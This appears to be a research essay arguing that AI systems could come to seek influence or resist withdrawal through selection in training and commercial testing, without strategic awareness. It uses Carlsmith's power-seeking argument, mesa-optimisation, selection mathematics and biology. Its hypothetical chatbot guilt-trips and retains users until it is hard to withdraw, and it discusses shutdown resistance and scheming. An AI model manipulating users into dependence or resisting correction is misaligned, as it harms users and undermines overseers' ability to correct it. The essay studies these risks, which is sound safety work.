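# Strategic Awareness in the Process That Produces AI Systems

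## Strategic awareness and the processes that shape an AI system

In the literature on risks from advanced AI, a system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume such a system. It pursues some goal, works out that people could switch it off before it succeeds, and acts to stop them. In these arguments, the dangerous reasoning happens inside the AI.

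Natural selection has produced countless organisms that avoid death, though hardly any of them have a concept of death. AI systems also come from processes that produce many variants and keep the ones that do well by some measure. An AI system might therefore act as if it wanted to survive, or to gain influence over people, even though nothing in it represents survival or influence. The search for effective behavior would have happened in training and in companies' choices about what to release, rather than in the system itself.

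Suppose a company runs a chatbot and judges each new version by user retention, the share of users who still use it a month later. One version happens to express disappointment when people say goodbye. More of its users come back, so the company keeps it and builds the next version on it. In the following round, the version with the highest retention is one that remembers personal details and brings them up, because its users find it a nuisance to start again with a rival product. After a few years, users depend on the chatbot and would protest loudly if the company withdrew it. The chatbot has become hard to withdraw, even though no version ever needed to represent the possibility of withdrawal.

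### Carlsmith's definition

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability of this at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The systems that concern him have three properties. The first is advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans towards objectives using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which requires that the models they plan with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and maintaining power over humans and the real-world environment. By power he means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different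 objectives.

As a rough test, he asks what extra computing power would do for the system and how an attempt to prevent people from switching it off would turn out. A strategically aware planner could answer both questions roughly as well as a person, and must also use that knowledge when it makes plans. A language model that answered both fluently would still not qualify if the answers played no part in how it chose what to do.

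AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is his example of a system without strategic awareness. It counts as an agentic planner because it selects moves by working out where they lead, but its model of the world covers only the Go board and doesn't represent a power switch.

Carlsmith allows that awareness comes in degrees, and he does not require any particular inner mechanism. A system qualifies if it is close enough to planning with such a model that the difference has no effect on predictions. Someone who treated the chatbot as a strategist trying to survive would correctly predict its behaviour at the end of a conversation, but could be wrong in a situation that its history never covered. Suppose, for instance, that it had access to the company's email and a memo arrived proposing to shut it down. A strategist would respond to the memo, but nothing in the chatbot as described would make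 it treat the memo differently from any other text.

Carlsmith's reason for placing strategic awareness in the trained system is that failures are easier to correct when the system does not seek power. A plane crash or a reactor meltdown does passive damage, and nuclear contamination is not trying to spread. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but the system does not try to gain or keep control, so its existing powers limit the harm and it does not resist when someone steps in. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and contain a problem like that before it threatened everyone.

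In a footnote to the same report, he grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than nuclear waste, because optimisation has shaped them to replicate. He sets them aside because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Yet a virus does keep spreading against determined human opposition, without a model of its opponents.

Carlsmith also sketches a version of his argument that avoids the language of agents. If a system reliably brings about some outcome across many complex circumstances, its behaviour may carry over to a new circumstance in which seeking power would bring about that outcome, so one should expect it to seek power there. He thinks the argument is stronger when it includes planning. Both versions attribute the tendency to the trained system. Philosophers dispute the argument even for trained systems. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence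 and power-seeking* that its leading defences fail to show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

### Inner and outer loops

Machine-learning researchers describe nested learning processes as loops. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" for meta-learning, in which one learning algorithm improves another. Several learners train in the inner loop, and the outer loop uses the results as data to learn which ways of learning work best.

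Population-based training, the method they study most closely, trains many learners in parallel for a set number of steps. The outer loop then scores them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This cycle repeats. The copies keep what a successful learner has learned as well as its settings, so the outer loop can spread a habit that the inner loop's own signal would not have favoured.

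The terms "inner" and "outer" also apply to wider processes, and which process counts as outer depends on the level. When a chatbot adapts its replies to what the user has typed, the training that shaped it is the outer process. In a product trial, that whole training run is an inner process that produces candidates for the trial.

Krueger and his co-authors distinguish incentives that are revealed to a learner from those that are hidden from it. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, driving the rest away raises the score, so the incentive to do so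 is present. A myopic learner, whose training signal counts only the present step, may never act on it. Adding an outer loop that compares learners over longer periods can reveal the incentive, even though the scoring rule has not changed.

The chatbot case has the same structure. If training rewards each reply separately, the reward signal doesn't connect a sad goodbye with a user's return three weeks later, but the company's choice between versions does.

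### Four outer loops

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. The training software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures an error or a reward, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect that measure, and adjusts them all slightly to improve it. For the chatbot, the measure might be a thumbs-up on a single reply. Developers pick the measure and the examples, but a fixed mathematical rule determines each change, and nobody reviews the changes one by one. Unlike natural selection, which acts on a population of rivals, gradient descent keeps adjusting one model. Carlsmith nonetheless groups the two together, because both reward good performance without directly setting a system's objectives. He gives an example from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a system that learns to leave mazes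 whose exits all carry a green arrow may have learned to find green arrows rather than exits.

Developer iteration happens between training runs, when staff change the data, the mix of rewards or the design, then train again and compare the results. Simon Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's account of this process for ChatGPT, in which staff take a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it on a broad set of ideal responses. For one update in April 2025, OpenAI also introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reported that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, including test scores and matters of taste such as expert testers' impressions of how a model behaves. People make the choices, guided by theories about what will work, so the variants are far from random.

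An A/B test varies which version of a product each user gets, usually at random, and compares an outcome between the groups. According to Interconnects, OpenAI's tests measured engagement time and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among a small set of real users. In the chatbot case the outcome is retention. A manager may read the results and decide, or the company may have fixed a rule in advance, such as releasing whichever version scores higher. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers found the April 2025 update slightly "off", but OpenAI decided to launch it because the A/B results were good. A company can also learn from an A/B test that a version wins without learning why, so the staff behind the imaginary chatbot might never find out that the goodbyes made the difference.

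Nobody directs deployment selection, which acts on all the models in circulation, including versions that other developers derive from them. Users, customers and imitators select among the models through what they use, pay for, copy and abandon, whether or not anyone measures the effect. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes this process in evolutionary terms. Developers who fine-tune a new model from an old one pass on its traits. New data and training objectives introduce variation, and benchmark scores create selection pressure by influencing deployment and funding. High-scoring models attract more use and so have more descendants. This account interprets a simulation of abstract populations and does not measure the real market. As an example of such inheritance, a firm that builds its own assistant on top of the popular chatbot gets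 the chatbot's way of saying goodbye along with its other traits, without having decided on it.

The loops differ in how much they can find and in the time span of the effects they measure. Feedback on a single reply covers effects over seconds, while a model's commercial success reflects effects that take months or years to appear.

### The outer-loop argument

The case for thinking that these loops could do the strategic work runs as follows.

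1. The processes that produce AI systems generate variants, and then keep, copy or reinforce the ones that score well on some result.
2. Some of those results depend on effects that the trained system does not represent and that its own training signal may leave out.
3. Behaviour that gains or keeps influence over people sometimes improves those results.
4. Variants differ in how much of this behaviour they show, and later versions inherit it.
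5. The process therefore tends to build up such behaviour over successive versions, whether or not any version has strategic awareness.
6. If the behaviour builds up faster than people notice and reverse it, humans could lose a great deal of control without any strategically aware AI system being involved.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with markets of twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and doing the same five-digit arithmetic. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other did not penalize mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. Each agent that went bankrupt was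 replaced by one with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

After 25 rounds, average accuracy in the first market had risen from 37% to 94%. In the second it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and the agents were writing about half as much. Their prompts had filled with lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Neither the agents nor the language model that reworded their prompts had been given the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. To check whether the rewording alone was responsible, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version that removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so selection is the likely cause of the collapse in the second market.

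The result supports premises 1, 2 and 4, and it shows the mechanism in premise 5 acting on one trait. Neither market priced both accuracy and tokens, yet accuracy fell when only tokens had a price, because this model calculates better when it writes out its working. But giving short wrong answers is not a way of gaining influence. The experiment does not test premise 3, and how often that premise holds for real products is an empirical question.

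Carlsmith's point about correction applies to premise 6. He could say that the chatbot, like the electrical grid, will not fight back once the company decides to change it. That seems right, but the company may not reach that decision. It tracks retention, and by that measure the behaviour looks like success, so someone would have to look for the problem with a different measure, and the company might have to give up revenue to fix it. Users' attachment is another obstacle, although a fixed one. A strategically aware system could invent a new defence in response to each attempt at correction, whereas the chatbot would need further rounds of selection to acquire one. The outer-loop argument is therefore strongest where the people able to make the correction have reasons not to, and weakest where they are watching closely and want to make it.

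### Who or what is aware

People who say that AI could become dangerous "without anyone intending it" may mean any of several things, and they call for different evidence.

They may mean that no part of the process is aware. The simulated market comes close, since neither the agents nor the model that reworded their prompts knew what was succeeding. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that their design leaves no possibility of scheming. But the researchers knew the rules, and they picked arithmetic because they knew that accuracy and token use go together. For the chatbot, the claim would hold only if an automatic rule released the version with the best retention and no one at the company asked what that version did differently. An investigator who searched the model for plans, or the staff's messages for intentions, would then find nothing. The evidence would be in the retention measure and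 the record of which versions survived.

A different claim is that the people who run the process are aware. The company's managers may understand that lonely users stay longer and that a chatbot that seems hurt will keep them. In that case, the company is using the model to carry out an ordinary commercial strategy. Carlsmith counts corporations and nations as "human" agents for his purposes, but adds that this need not make them innocuous. Many cases fall between this one and the last. For example, staff may know that a number went up but have only an uneasy sense of why, which is roughly how the testers' doubts about the April 2025 update read.

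The claim may instead be that AI systems helping to run the process are aware. Developers increasingly let AI agents propose changes to programs, or to the agents themselves, test the results and keep the improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls this agent-directed evolution and models it mathematically. In the model, the agent decides how many variants of itself to generate, evaluates them and keeps the best. If the evaluation aims at the wrong target, trying more variants brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its measured performance improves. The agent does not need to understand power for this to happen. The prompt-rewording model in the simulated market likewise helps to run a selection process without knowing what the process favours. An AI that did understand power would bring back Carlsmith's original worry, but the awareness would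 be in the system that does the selecting instead of the one that users talk to.

Carlsmith's own report contains a case that does not fit neatly into these distinctions. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several specialised systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and others carry out parts of the plans. None of them is strategically aware, but he says the combination is. He stresses that someone designed this combination to plan. It is harder to say whether a combination that nobody designed to plan, such as a chatbot company with its tests and its users, could also meet his definition.

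## Theory: what selection can find without foresight

In the outer-loop argument, selection produces results that would normally seem to need a planner. Biologists and statisticians have worked out much of the mathematics of selection, which gives some idea of how many of those results selection could produce without one, and how fast.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

The discrete replicator equation is a standard model of selection. It divides a population into types and gives each type a fitness, the average number of copies that one member leaves in the next round. Each type's share of the population then changes as follows:

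new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Mean fitness is the average across the whole population, so a type spreads if its fitness is above average. The equation has no term for why its fitness is higher.

Suppose that 1% of the chatbots in use belong to a version that expresses disappointment when users say goodbye, and that in each round this version leaves 5% more copies than the others. If the others have a fitness of 1, mean fitness is 1.0005, and the version's share rises to about 1.05% after one round. Its odds, meaning its share divided by the combined share of the others, start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.05 every round. They become even after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 rounds, or about 94.2, so after 95 rounds the version makes up just over half of the population. This would take 284 rounds if the version started at one in a million, or 462 if it started at 1% but had an advantage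 of only 1%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, has the same form. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true), divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Shares correspond to probabilities, fitness to likelihood, and mean fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. Harper and Shalizi independently noticed this correspondence in 2009, as Iacovacci (2026) recounts in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*.

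A population can store information that none of its members has. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how with a model of AI agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The agents belong to many lineages, each made up of copies of one agent, and each lineage finishes the task in a fixed proportion of cases. In every round the environment rewards one of the two choices, and agents that made the other choice leave no copies. Suppose that the lineages start out evenly spread between never finishing the task and always finishing it, and that the environment rewards finishing in 8 of the first 10 rounds. The average agent alive afterwards finishes the task 75% of the time. A Bayesian statistician who began with no opinion and saw the same ten results would also put the chance that finishing is rewarded next at 75%. The record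 of past rewards exists only in the relative sizes of the lineages, since no lineage has changed its habits and no agent has kept count.

The equation also applies to things that do not reproduce. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites earlier proofs that the same dynamics describe agents learning by trial and error. The shares are then the probabilities that one learner picks each possible action.

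Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating obeys the replicator equation, but it doesn't follow that everything obeying the equation is drawing inferences. Iacovacci points out that the match is exact only for pure selection in an infinite population, and that it breaks down once mutation creates new types. He prefers to describe evolution as a series of experiments in which each mutant offspring is the treated case, its parent is the control, and selection keeps the mutations that do no harm. An A/B test works in nearly the same way, with the old version of a product as the parent.

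### How strong is the search?

Selection can also be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Raising the odds from 1:99 to even takes 6.6 bits, and each round in the example above added 0.07 bits.

When a developer trains 16 versions and releases the best, the choice supplies at most 4 bits of information, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one version out of 16. It supplies fewer if the staff already knew that some versions were hopeless or if the measurement is noisy.

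Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of results. For picking the best of n candidates it comes to

ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive this by ranking everything the process might produce on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An unselected candidate is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n lands at position u with a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the chance of landing there by that factor. The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the positions where winners land. At the top the logarithm is ln n, but most winners land slightly lower, which reduces the average by (n − 1)/n. For 16 candidates the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

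The shift grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates, which gives a shift of about 10 nats. That is five and a half times the shift from 16 candidates, with 3,750 times as many candidates.

The candidates were replies from a language model, scored by a smaller model trained to predict preferences. A large "gold" model stood in for the human judges whose preferences the smaller one had to predict. As the researchers selected harder, the gold model's rating of the winning replies rose at first and then fell, because harder selection increasingly found replies that the small model overrated. Blind search is good at finding such replies, even without a theory of where a measure is wrong, because errors in a candidate's favour help raise its score.

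The amount of feedback sets another ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which a developer chooses among candidates after seeing the results of M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2M))

where σ is the spread in quality among candidates and K is the divergence that the developer allows. (The full formula has a further term for how many candidates are relevant to a given prompt, which I leave out here by treating all of them as relevant.)

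Ten comparisons cap the gain at about 2.5σ, however hard the developer optimises, and 300,000 comparisons, the most used in the experiments, cap it at about 5.2σ. Formulas of this shape closely fitted the results of tests with language models. The theoretical model treats the candidates' qualities as independent of one another, so gains cannot build up. But a company that builds each version on the last winner can add one round's gain to the next.

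### Comparing the loops

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. So we can only roughly compare the four outer loops.

| Loop | Information per step | Time horizon | Consequences it can register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A small correction to every parameter, based on a batch of scored examples | One reply or one training task | Whatever the loss or reward scores |
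| Developer iteration | A choice among a few candidates, plus the staff's ideas about what went wrong | Days to months | Test results, complaints, press coverage and anything else that staff notice |
| A/B test | At most 1 bit for two versions, or 4 bits for sixteen | The length of the trial | The chosen measure, such as retention |
| Deployment selection | Many customers' choices, which rarely isolate a single trait | Months to years | Use, revenue, copying and withdrawal |

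A company that tested 16 versions every week for a year would get at most 208 bits of information from its tests. A training run on a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could use up to a million bits. Gradient descent also uses feedback more efficiently because it corrects each parameter separately, whereas testing whole versions does not show which of their differences mattered.

The slower loops matter because they can select on outcomes that gradient descent cannot. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters using an error or reward that does not reflect whether the company will later copy the model or withdraw it. In the market, a withdrawn model stops having descendants, even if nobody writes that into an objective.

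Weak selection leaves room for traits that do not help a system get selected. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls this room "slack". A low-slack training process is like a finance firm that fires anyone whose profits slip, and a high-slack one is like a firm where people can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make some money. He guesses that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, has less slack than later reinforcement learning, and thinks that evolution has left humans with a good deal. By the same reasoning, a selection loop that supplies only a few bits of information a week should have plenty of slack. It may also miss small advantages. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 9,500 users in each group of an A/B test to detect a rise in retention from 40% to 42%. A popular chatbot has enough users for that, but a small firm's product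 may not.

### Hedging without knowing the odds

Even so, selection over many rounds can produce behaviour that looks like prudence. In Brennan and colleagues' main example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Every agent in a lineage faces the same outcome at the same time. Agents that made the rewarded choice each leave m copies, and the rest leave none.

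An agent that always finishes the task succeeds 80% of the time, and no single agent can do better. But a lineage made up entirely of such agents dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule. On average this happens in the fifth generation, and the chance of surviving twenty generations is about 1%.

Now let a share f of the lineage finish the task while the rest obey the rule. The lineage grows by a factor of m × f in a generation that rewards the task and m × (1 − f) in one that rewards the rule. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

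ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

The long-run growth rate is highest where 0.8/f equals 0.2/(1 − f), which is at f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore divides its agents in the same proportions as the frequencies in its environment. Each of its agents succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some of them survive every generation. A lineage that sends 95% of its agents to the task is typically only about a quarter as large as the matching lineage after ten generations. In gambling and investing, the same result is called the Kelly criterion, a rule for dividing money between bets.

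Nothing in the model estimates a risk, though an observer might well conclude that the matching lineage was insuring itself. Training on individual success can even push agents away from matching. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in an environment of this kind. Networks trained to maximise each agent's own reward moved towards always taking the likelier action, which destroys a lineage. Networks trained to predict which action the environment would reward, using their whole history, came close to matching.

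The result depends on strong assumptions: the odds stay the same from one generation to the next, the lineage is large enough that chance doesn't affect how it divides, a wrong choice leaves no copies, and all the agents share one outcome. If they share it only half the time and otherwise face separate outcomes, the best share rises from 80% to about 88%, and if they never share it, the lineage does best by always finishing the task. A platform's policy might affect every copy of a model at once, whereas users usually judge their own copies separately. Under a more lenient rule that lets rule-breakers keep a tenth of their copies, the best share is 89%, and once they keep a fifth, the lineage does best by always breaking the rule. Companies often patch a model after a scandal and keep selling it, which is closer to the lenient case.

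### Patterns that gain influence

The agents in this model don't affect what the environment rewards, but the chatbot that makes its users dependent on it does, so the analogy with learning fails here. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) explains that Bayesian inference is a special case of the replicator equation, because in general a type's fitness can depend on the make-up of the whole population. A hypothesis does not become truer when more people believe it, but a chatbot may well become harder to leave when more people use it. A population that adapts to what users want can also change what they want.

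Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that selection can favour influence-seeking. In one form of the argument, developers search through many policies (ways of choosing actions) that understand the world well. Some of those policies will seek influence, and they will do well in training because that is a good way to obtain it. Many different goals make influence useful, while the developers' intended goal is a narrow target, so the search may find influence-seekers more often than well-behaved policies. This form of the argument requires the trained system to have strategic awareness.

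However, Christiano has said that he worries most about influence-seeking that emerges from selection inside a system, starting from random variation. In its simplest form, that process needs no understanding at the start. If a habit of the model, or a routine in the company that runs it, happens to make people repeat or extend that habit or routine, it will become more common, for the same reason that the version with the 5% advantage spread.

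One critic replied with the example of an AI system trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. If a system with the wrong goals would behave well in order to gain influence, the critic asked, why did the boat not finish the race and keep its supervisors happy? The critic's own first answer was that the boat had no model of its supervisors. That is a fair reason not to expect deception from a system whose environment is so limited, but it doesn't weaken the selection argument, which depends on whether gaining influence has been rewarded over many rounds of selection.

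### What selection cannot do

Selection can only act on differences between variants. In Iacovacci's analysis, one round of selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. In the example of the chatbot version with a 5% advantage, mean fitness rises about 25 times faster when the version makes up half the population than when it makes up 1%. As its share approaches 100%, the improvement slows to a stop because the variation runs out. Any further gain has to come from new variants, since selection cannot spread a trait that no variant has.

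Selection also needs feedback good enough to tell the variants apart. Gao and colleagues found that scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and selecting more strongly on such a score finds little of value.

The most important limit for the outer-loop argument is that selection cannot prepare a population for an event that has never happened. Brennan and colleagues describe a sandbox, a test environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether agents finished the task. Each generation, a lineage that keeps a fifth of its agents obeying a rule the scorer does not check grows 0.8 times as fast as one that never obeys it. After twenty generations, it is about 1% of its rival's size. Keeping some agents obedient would have saved the lineage outside the sandbox, but this hedge disappears because the event it guards against has not yet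 occurred.

The same applies to being switched off. Withdrawal exerts selection pressure only if companies withdraw some versions and keep others, often enough and for reasons connected to how the versions behave. The first serious attempt to shut down a whole family of models would meet no defence that had evolved to resist shutdown, though it might meet one that had evolved for other reasons, such as users' attachment to the models, which selection for retention had favoured. Outer loops are therefore well suited to building resistance to recurring pressures, such as customers leaving or managers cutting budgets, but poorly suited to preparing for a confrontation that happens once.

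### Does strong selection produce planners?

Selection could get round this limit by producing something that plans. Natural selection did this when it produced humans, who can prepare for dangers that none of their ancestors met. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when machine learning would do the same. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, which they call the base optimiser. If the model it trains is also an optimiser, they call that model a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below".

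By this definition, the chatbot keeps users the way a bottle cap keeps water in, without being an optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so users staying does not show that the model is trying to keep them. Most organisms, such as plants, similarly follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains, however, pursue goals of their own, and people sometimes act against evolution's "objective", as when they decide not to have children.

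*Risks from Learned Optimization* bases its argument for expecting mesa-optimisers on compression. Some tasks demand very complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour simple models. A model that stores a method of searching for good actions can be much simpler than one that stores the right action for every situation. Strong selection on a wide enough range of tasks should therefore tend to produce models that search for good actions.

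*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, disputes the last step. A short program that searches may take an enormous amount of computation, but a neural network has a fixed budget of computation and memory for each output. Evaluating candidates uses up some of the budget that could have gone into a better direct response. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters within that budget and puts little or no pressure on the length of the program, so it may produce a large bundle of heuristics. According to the post, evolution does reward compression, because a small genome has to encode a whole brain.

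The post grants that search might still work better in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Its argument also does not rule out other kinds of goal-directed behaviour, such as that of a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that evaluating long lists of candidates is only the crudest kind of search. Good problem-solvers, including people, spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and he would count any general method for solving problems as search. Much of the disagreement is about that definition. If Wentworth's broad sense is the relevant one, the computation needed to check candidates one by one is weak evidence about whether training will produce planners.

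The premise of a fixed budget has also weakened since 2022. Developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets a model spend far more computation on hard questions than on easy ones and try several approaches. This makes search more practical for the trained system and the compression argument harder to dismiss. But like AlphaGo, a model could still become a good planner in one domain, such as coding, without representing the people who can switch it off. Whether its planning extends to them depends in part on whether training rewards tasks that require knowledge of them, and many tasks companies want agents to do, such as managing staff, negotiating and running projects, plainly require it.

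## Biology: survival behaviour without a concept of death

The comparison between AI systems and organisms depends on two claims. Biologists have good evidence that survival behaviour doesn't require a concept of death, with a qualification about some of the more intelligent animals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI development resembles natural selection closely enough to have similar effects.

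### How bacteria avoid poison

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle, and the cell runs in a fairly straight line for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a random new direction. The cell cannot steer and can only adjust how soon it tumbles.

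When receptor proteins in the cell's membrane respond to certain repellent chemicals, they activate an enzyme that modifies a small protein called CheY. The modified CheY makes the filaments reverse. Slower reactions reset the receptors, so the cell responds to how the concentration has changed over the last few seconds. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles sooner, and if it is falling, the cell keeps running. Runs that happen to lead away from the source therefore last longer than runs towards it, and on average the cell moves away.

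Differences in reproduction are enough to establish a system like this. Suppose a mutation happens to make a receptor respond to a poison. Cells with the mutation spend less time near the poison and divide every 20 minutes, while the others divide every 21. After a day of unlimited growth, the mutants have doubled 72 times and the others about 68.6 times, so each original mutant has nearly 11 times as many descendants as each of the others.

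Nothing in this chemistry represents death, or even harm. In the 1970s the biochemists Wung-Wai Tso and Julius Adler tested chemicals on *E. coli* and found that most of those that repelled the bacteria were harmful. But the bacteria also swam away from some harmless substances and failed to avoid some poisons. One would expect these errors if natural selection had shaped the cells to respond to particular chemicals that their ancestors often met.

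### Playing dead

Feigning death looks much more like a plan, though in the Virginia opossum it appears to be involuntary. When a predator seizes an opossum, the opossum may fall on its side with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. Its heart and breathing slow, it drools and defecates, and glands near its anus release a foul-smelling green fluid. It can stay like this for minutes or hours before it gets up and walks off.

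Researchers have watched selection change a simpler version of the behaviour. Red flour beetles feign death by going rigid when disturbed, some for much longer than others. In the early 2000s Takahisa Miyatake and colleagues bred one line from the beetles that stayed rigid longest and another from those that recovered soonest. The lines diverged steadily over the generations, so the difference was heritable. When the researchers put the beetles in with a jumping spider, it killed fewer of the long-feigning ones. Later work found that the lines also differed in their brain levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger, and that long-feigning beetles moved about less and their males mated less successfully. The beetles that feign longest should therefore leave the most descendants where spiders are common and fewer where spiders are rare, without any beetle having to understand why.

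Predators may let go of limp prey for several reasons. Some attack only things that move, some loosen their grip once the struggling stops, and some may avoid meat that smells rotten. The philosopher Susana Monsó thinks these explanations are too simple for the opossum, because it would not need such a complete display to put off a predator that responded only to movement or smell. She argues that the display probably evolved because generations of predators distinguished living animals from dead ones and lost interest in opossums that seemed dead. On her account, the predators' concept of death shaped the behaviour, and the opossum did not need one.

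This is an inference from how elaborate the display is, and nobody has tested the minds of the ancestral predators. If Monsó is right, selection can fit an animal's trait very closely to a concept the animal lacks. The imaginary chatbot that expresses disappointment at goodbyes would be a similar case. Its users know what a hurt friend sounds like, and their reactions determine which goodbyes bring them back, whether or not the model has any concept of hurt.

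### What animals understand about death

Psychologists who study children divide the adult concept of death into five ideas: a dead body no longer functions, it will not start functioning again, all living things die, death has certain causes, and I will die too. Monsó's minimal concept of death keeps only the first two. An animal has this concept if it can recognise, with some reliability, that a dead individual no longer does what living ones of its kind do, and that this is permanent.

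She set a low bar because she thinks researchers have wrongly taken the human concept as the standard and have looked mainly for grief. A predator may understand death well without being sad about it. She expects to find the concept in animals that are clever enough, have plenty of experience with the dying and the dead, and have an emotional reason to pay attention to them.

Removing the dead is not enough to show that an animal understands death. Ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but in 1958 the biologist E. O. Wilson and colleagues reported that the behaviour is triggered by oleic acid, a product of decomposition. When they dabbed it on healthy ants, nestmates carried the live, struggling ants to the refuse pile too, and kept doing so until the ants had cleaned themselves.

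The evidence from mammals is harder to interpret. Two chimpanzee mothers at Bossou in Guinea carried their dead infants for 19 and 68 days, by which time the bodies had mummified. The mothers may not have realised that the infants were dead, or they may have known and been unwilling to let go. African elephants in Kenya spent more time investigating the skulls and ivory of elephants than the skulls of other large animals, but they showed no preference for the skulls of their own relatives. Their interest doesn't prove that they connect a skull with death.

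Organisms generally avoid death without a concept of it, though some animals may understand that others die, with chimpanzees among the likelier candidates. Researchers have not shown that any animal other than a human expects its own death, and survival behaviour doesn't seem to depend on that expectation. A gazelle running from a lion has to fear lions, but it need not think about what would happen if the lion caught it. In an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes animals as having a flexible set of more immediate goals, such as food, safety and status. These goals tended to help their ancestors reproduce.

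### Reasons that nobody has

A common cuckoo hatches in the nest of another species. Within days, still blind and naked, the chick works the other eggs onto its back and pushes them out of the nest. The reason for doing this is that the chick then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but neither the chick nor its mother, which left soon after laying, knows that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this a free-floating rationale, a reason that explains a behaviour although nothing, including the organism, represents it. Chicks that threw out the eggs ate better and left more descendants, so today's chicks do the same.

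Reasons like this are easy to invent. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues told plausible stories about what traits were for and rarely checked them. Dennett defended the practice as a way of finding hypotheses to test. The cuckoo's rationale can be tested by comparison with cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests but whose chicks leave the hosts' young alone. In 2004 Rebecca Kilner and colleagues found that cowbird chicks grew better in company, because the extra begging brought more food to the nest and the cowbird took more than its share. The cowbird chick benefits from its nestmates and leaves them alone, as expected if food is the reason.

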